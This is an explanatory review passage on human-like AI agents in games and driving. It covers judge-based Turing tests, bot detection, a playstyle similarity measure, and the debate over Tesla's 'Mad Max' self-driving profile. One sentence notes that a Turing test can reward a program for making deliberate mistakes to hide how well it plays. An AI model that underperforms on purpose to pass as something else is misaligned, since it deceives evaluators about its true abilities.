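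Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, looked for the behaviours that had distinguished these agents from people. The agents swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The team penalised all three behaviours and let a new agent turn by finer angles. They showed 192 judges six pairs of videos each. The median judge identified the person in five of six pairs against the older agents, but in only three of six against the new one, the number expected from guessing.

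The new agent passed this test without imitating anyone. A few penalties were enough because the task was simple, with about 12 seconds of running and no opponents. The test is also fairly coarse. Six pairs per judge allow only seven possible scores, so the judges could do slightly better than guessing and still have a median score of three.

When explaining their choices, judges mostly mentioned smooth movement, a clear purpose and sensible responses to the surroundings, but they disagreed about what these cues meant. Accurate judges more often took smoothness as a sign of a person, while inaccurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine. Some judges imagined a real person running, and objected to a jump from a height that would cause injury. Others imagined someone holding a controller, and attributed a brief bump into a wall to distraction.

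Milani and colleagues think both readings of "human-like" can be useful. A bot that tests an unfinished game should move like someone holding a controller, while a character in a story should move like a person in that world. They also cite research in which players enjoyed human-like opponents more, so human-likeness and preference probably overlap somewhat in games.

Agents that copy human recordings don't necessarily look human. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot hand to open doors, hammer nails, twirl a pen and move a ball. The researchers cut human demonstrations into short sequences of movements, and the agents learned through reinforcement learning to choose among versions of these sequences. Nineteen judges then compared videos of the agents with videos of people. The table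 shows how often judges mistook an agent for the human in this study and the two navigation studies. A rate of 50 per cent would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

| Study | How the agent learned | Judges chose the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | Reward, numbers as input | 23% |
| Devlin and colleagues | Reward, numbers and depth image | 16% |
| Milani and colleagues | Reward with penalties for unnatural movement | 50% (median judge) |
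| Guo and colleagues | Behaviour cloning | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues | Reward and demonstrations, free choice of movement | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues | The same, limited to human-like sequences | 39% |

The cloned hand looked no more human than a hand trained mainly for success, probably because it completed only 11 per cent of its tasks. The hand trained for success looked unnatural because it opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of the hand, which one judge described as "a weird gesture". Limiting this hand to human-like sequences made it more convincing but lowered its average success rate from 68 to 52 per cent.

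A complete match offers many more cues than a short run or a single task. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes MLMove, a model that learned movement from recordings of professionals playing a team shooting game. Fifteen people, from novices to top-ranked players, watched four versions of each of eight rounds and ranked the versions by how well the movement matched what they expected of humans. Real players ranked first and MLMove second, ahead of a scripted bot and the game's own commercial bot.

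Experts noticed that MLMove's characters worked together, but also jittered back and forth and checked areas they had already cleared. The characters could be too aggressive when avenging a teammate and too passive when supporting one. Some also survived whole rounds by holding back, which the researchers attribute to a cautious strategy that appeared in the training data but not in the test rounds. Real players used that strategy, so behaviour learned from people can still look wrong in a situation where those people would have acted differently.

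The same team tried having experts play with and against the bots, but the experts were too absorbed in the game to judge anyone's movement. So a bot that fails close inspection may still satisfy the people it was built for.

Software is more likely than a busy player to recognize a bot. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) trained a network to detect bots in a tactical war game. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed bots and no false alarms. They list superhuman aim, instant reactions and a lack of idle play among the common signs of a bot. The lack of idle play is a problem for developers who clean their data, because filters like the one Magne and colleagues used for NitroGen remove idling.

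Świechowski and Ślęzak also point out that "human-like" is a vague target, because a child, a casual player and a professional play differently. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that a Turing test can reward deliberate mistakes, since playing too well may give a chess program away. The usual test in chess measures how often a program chooses the same move as a human. This test needs no judges, but according to *CogniPlay* (2025) it doesn't establish human-likeness by itself.

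### Measuring the distance between two styles

Developers who want to check a particular style need a measure that compares two players directly. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) develops one that compares how the players acted in similar situations and needs only recordings of what each player saw and did.

Two screens almost never match exactly, so an encoder network first sorts the images into a limited set of discrete states, for example 2²⁰ of them. It learns states that contain enough information to roughly rebuild the image and to predict the player's action. Training it to predict the action is essential, because without that, two recordings from a racing simulator shared only about one state on average, compared with nearly 190 with it.

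For each state s that both players visited, the method then compares their distributions of actions using the Wasserstein distance d(s), a form of the optimal-transport distance that Tian and Goel used to rank simulated traffic. If one driver always steers straight ahead and the other always steers 10 degrees to the left, the distance is 10 degrees.

An exponential turns each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, and the final score is

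S(A, B) = Σ exp(−d(s)/d̄) / N

where the sum runs over the shared states, d̄ is the average distance across all comparisons, and N is the number of states that at least one of the players visited. Suppose two drivers visit ten states between them and share six. They act identically in four of these, which contribute 1 each, and differ by the average distance in the other two, which contribute 0.37 each. The score is 4.74/10, or about 0.47.

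Dividing by the six shared states instead would give 0.79. The lower score counts the four unshared states as complete disagreement. This makes sense if a cautious driver's style keeps them from ever getting close behind a lorry, but it is misleading if the other driver just met more lorries. Comparing actions only in shared states avoids that problem, which also affected StyleDrive's labels, but it ignores any part of a style that consists of avoiding certain situations.

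Lin tested an earlier version of the measure, which used only the distances in shared states, on six people playing a racing game who were told to keep to distinct styles, such as braking or drifting through corners. It matched recordings to the right style in 93 to nearly 100 per cent of tests, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The final version was more than 90 per cent accurate with only 512 pairs of images and actions, so it could identify a style before a game ends.

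These were acted styles, which are probably easier to separate than people's everyday habits. The earlier version also distinguished 20 Atari agents with 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the game. Some of these agents differed only in the random numbers used in training. A measure this sensitive can respond to differences that no player would notice or care about, so a developer would still need to ask people which differences matter.

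### Sloth, Hurry and Mad Max

Drivers can already choose between styles in some cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a person must supervise, offered profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry. In October 2025 Tesla added one called Sloth, according to Gizmodo, and brought back one called Mad Max. Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry in its release notes for Mad Max, and promoted the mode to drivers running late, as EVXL reported in *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025).

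Within about a week, some drivers reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

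NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the system. It covered 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Because that investigation began before Tesla released Mad Max, its figures don't show how dangerous the mode is.

Tesla has not disclosed how it trained these profiles. They could come from separate sets of demonstrations, a style input, different rewards or a few adjustable settings. The case is therefore evidence about demand and responsibility, but not about whether any method in the earlier sections works. Offering a fast mode shows only that the company expects some people to want it, not how many use it or whether their passengers like it. Demand for a fast mode need not contradict the simulator studies, since a person who is late for work may choose a style they would normally dislike.

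### Common driving that breaks the rules

Many people drive slightly above the speed limit, so a model trained to imitate recordings of their driving will too. People disagree about whether a company should let customers select this behaviour.

Supporters can argue for letting automated cars speed because a car that keeps strictly to the limit while everyone else goes faster forces people to brake or overtake. Tesla's manual describes a setting that lets drivers choose a margin above the limit to match the surrounding traffic, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Automated cars also need to be predictable, and Milani and colleagues note that human drivers can anticipate a car more easily if it behaves like a person. Some other violations are sensible too, such as crossing a line to get around a broken-down lorry. Supporters can add that the driver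 chose the mode, is supervising it and remains legally responsible.

Critics reply that common behaviour isn't necessarily acceptable. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of Teslas driving at least 15 miles per hour over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. It argues that the system is breaking the law deliberately, since the cameras can read these signs. That claim is too strong if the system learned the behaviour by imitation, since a cloned policy can roll through a stop sign simply because people in the recordings did. But the company can still test for the behaviour and train it away, so leaving it in, or selling a mode that strengthens it, is a choice.

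The choice of driving style also affects other people. A ten-mile trip takes about 15 minutes at 40 miles per hour and about 11 minutes at 55. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it increases by almost 90 per cent. The driver saves about four minutes, but pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the added risk. A software profile can also repeat the same speeding violation across a whole fleet, affecting far more roads than one speeding driver would.

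Keeping up with traffic is a reasonable argument for slightly exceeding the speed limit on a fast road, and avoiding an obstacle is a reasonable argument for crossing a line. Neither justifies a general preference for speeding or ignoring stop signs. Most of what makes a driving style feel brisk doesn't require breaking rules. A developer could let customers choose quicker acceleration, shorter waits at junctions and earlier overtaking, but not whether the car obeys speed limits and stop signs.

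The argument that the driver accepts responsibility is weaker when the customer is only a passenger. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition over claims that Tesla's Robotaxis were speeding in active school zones. The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. A robotaxi passenger doesn't supervise the driving, so NHTSA's answer about Mad Max doesn't settle who is responsible for the robotaxi's speed.
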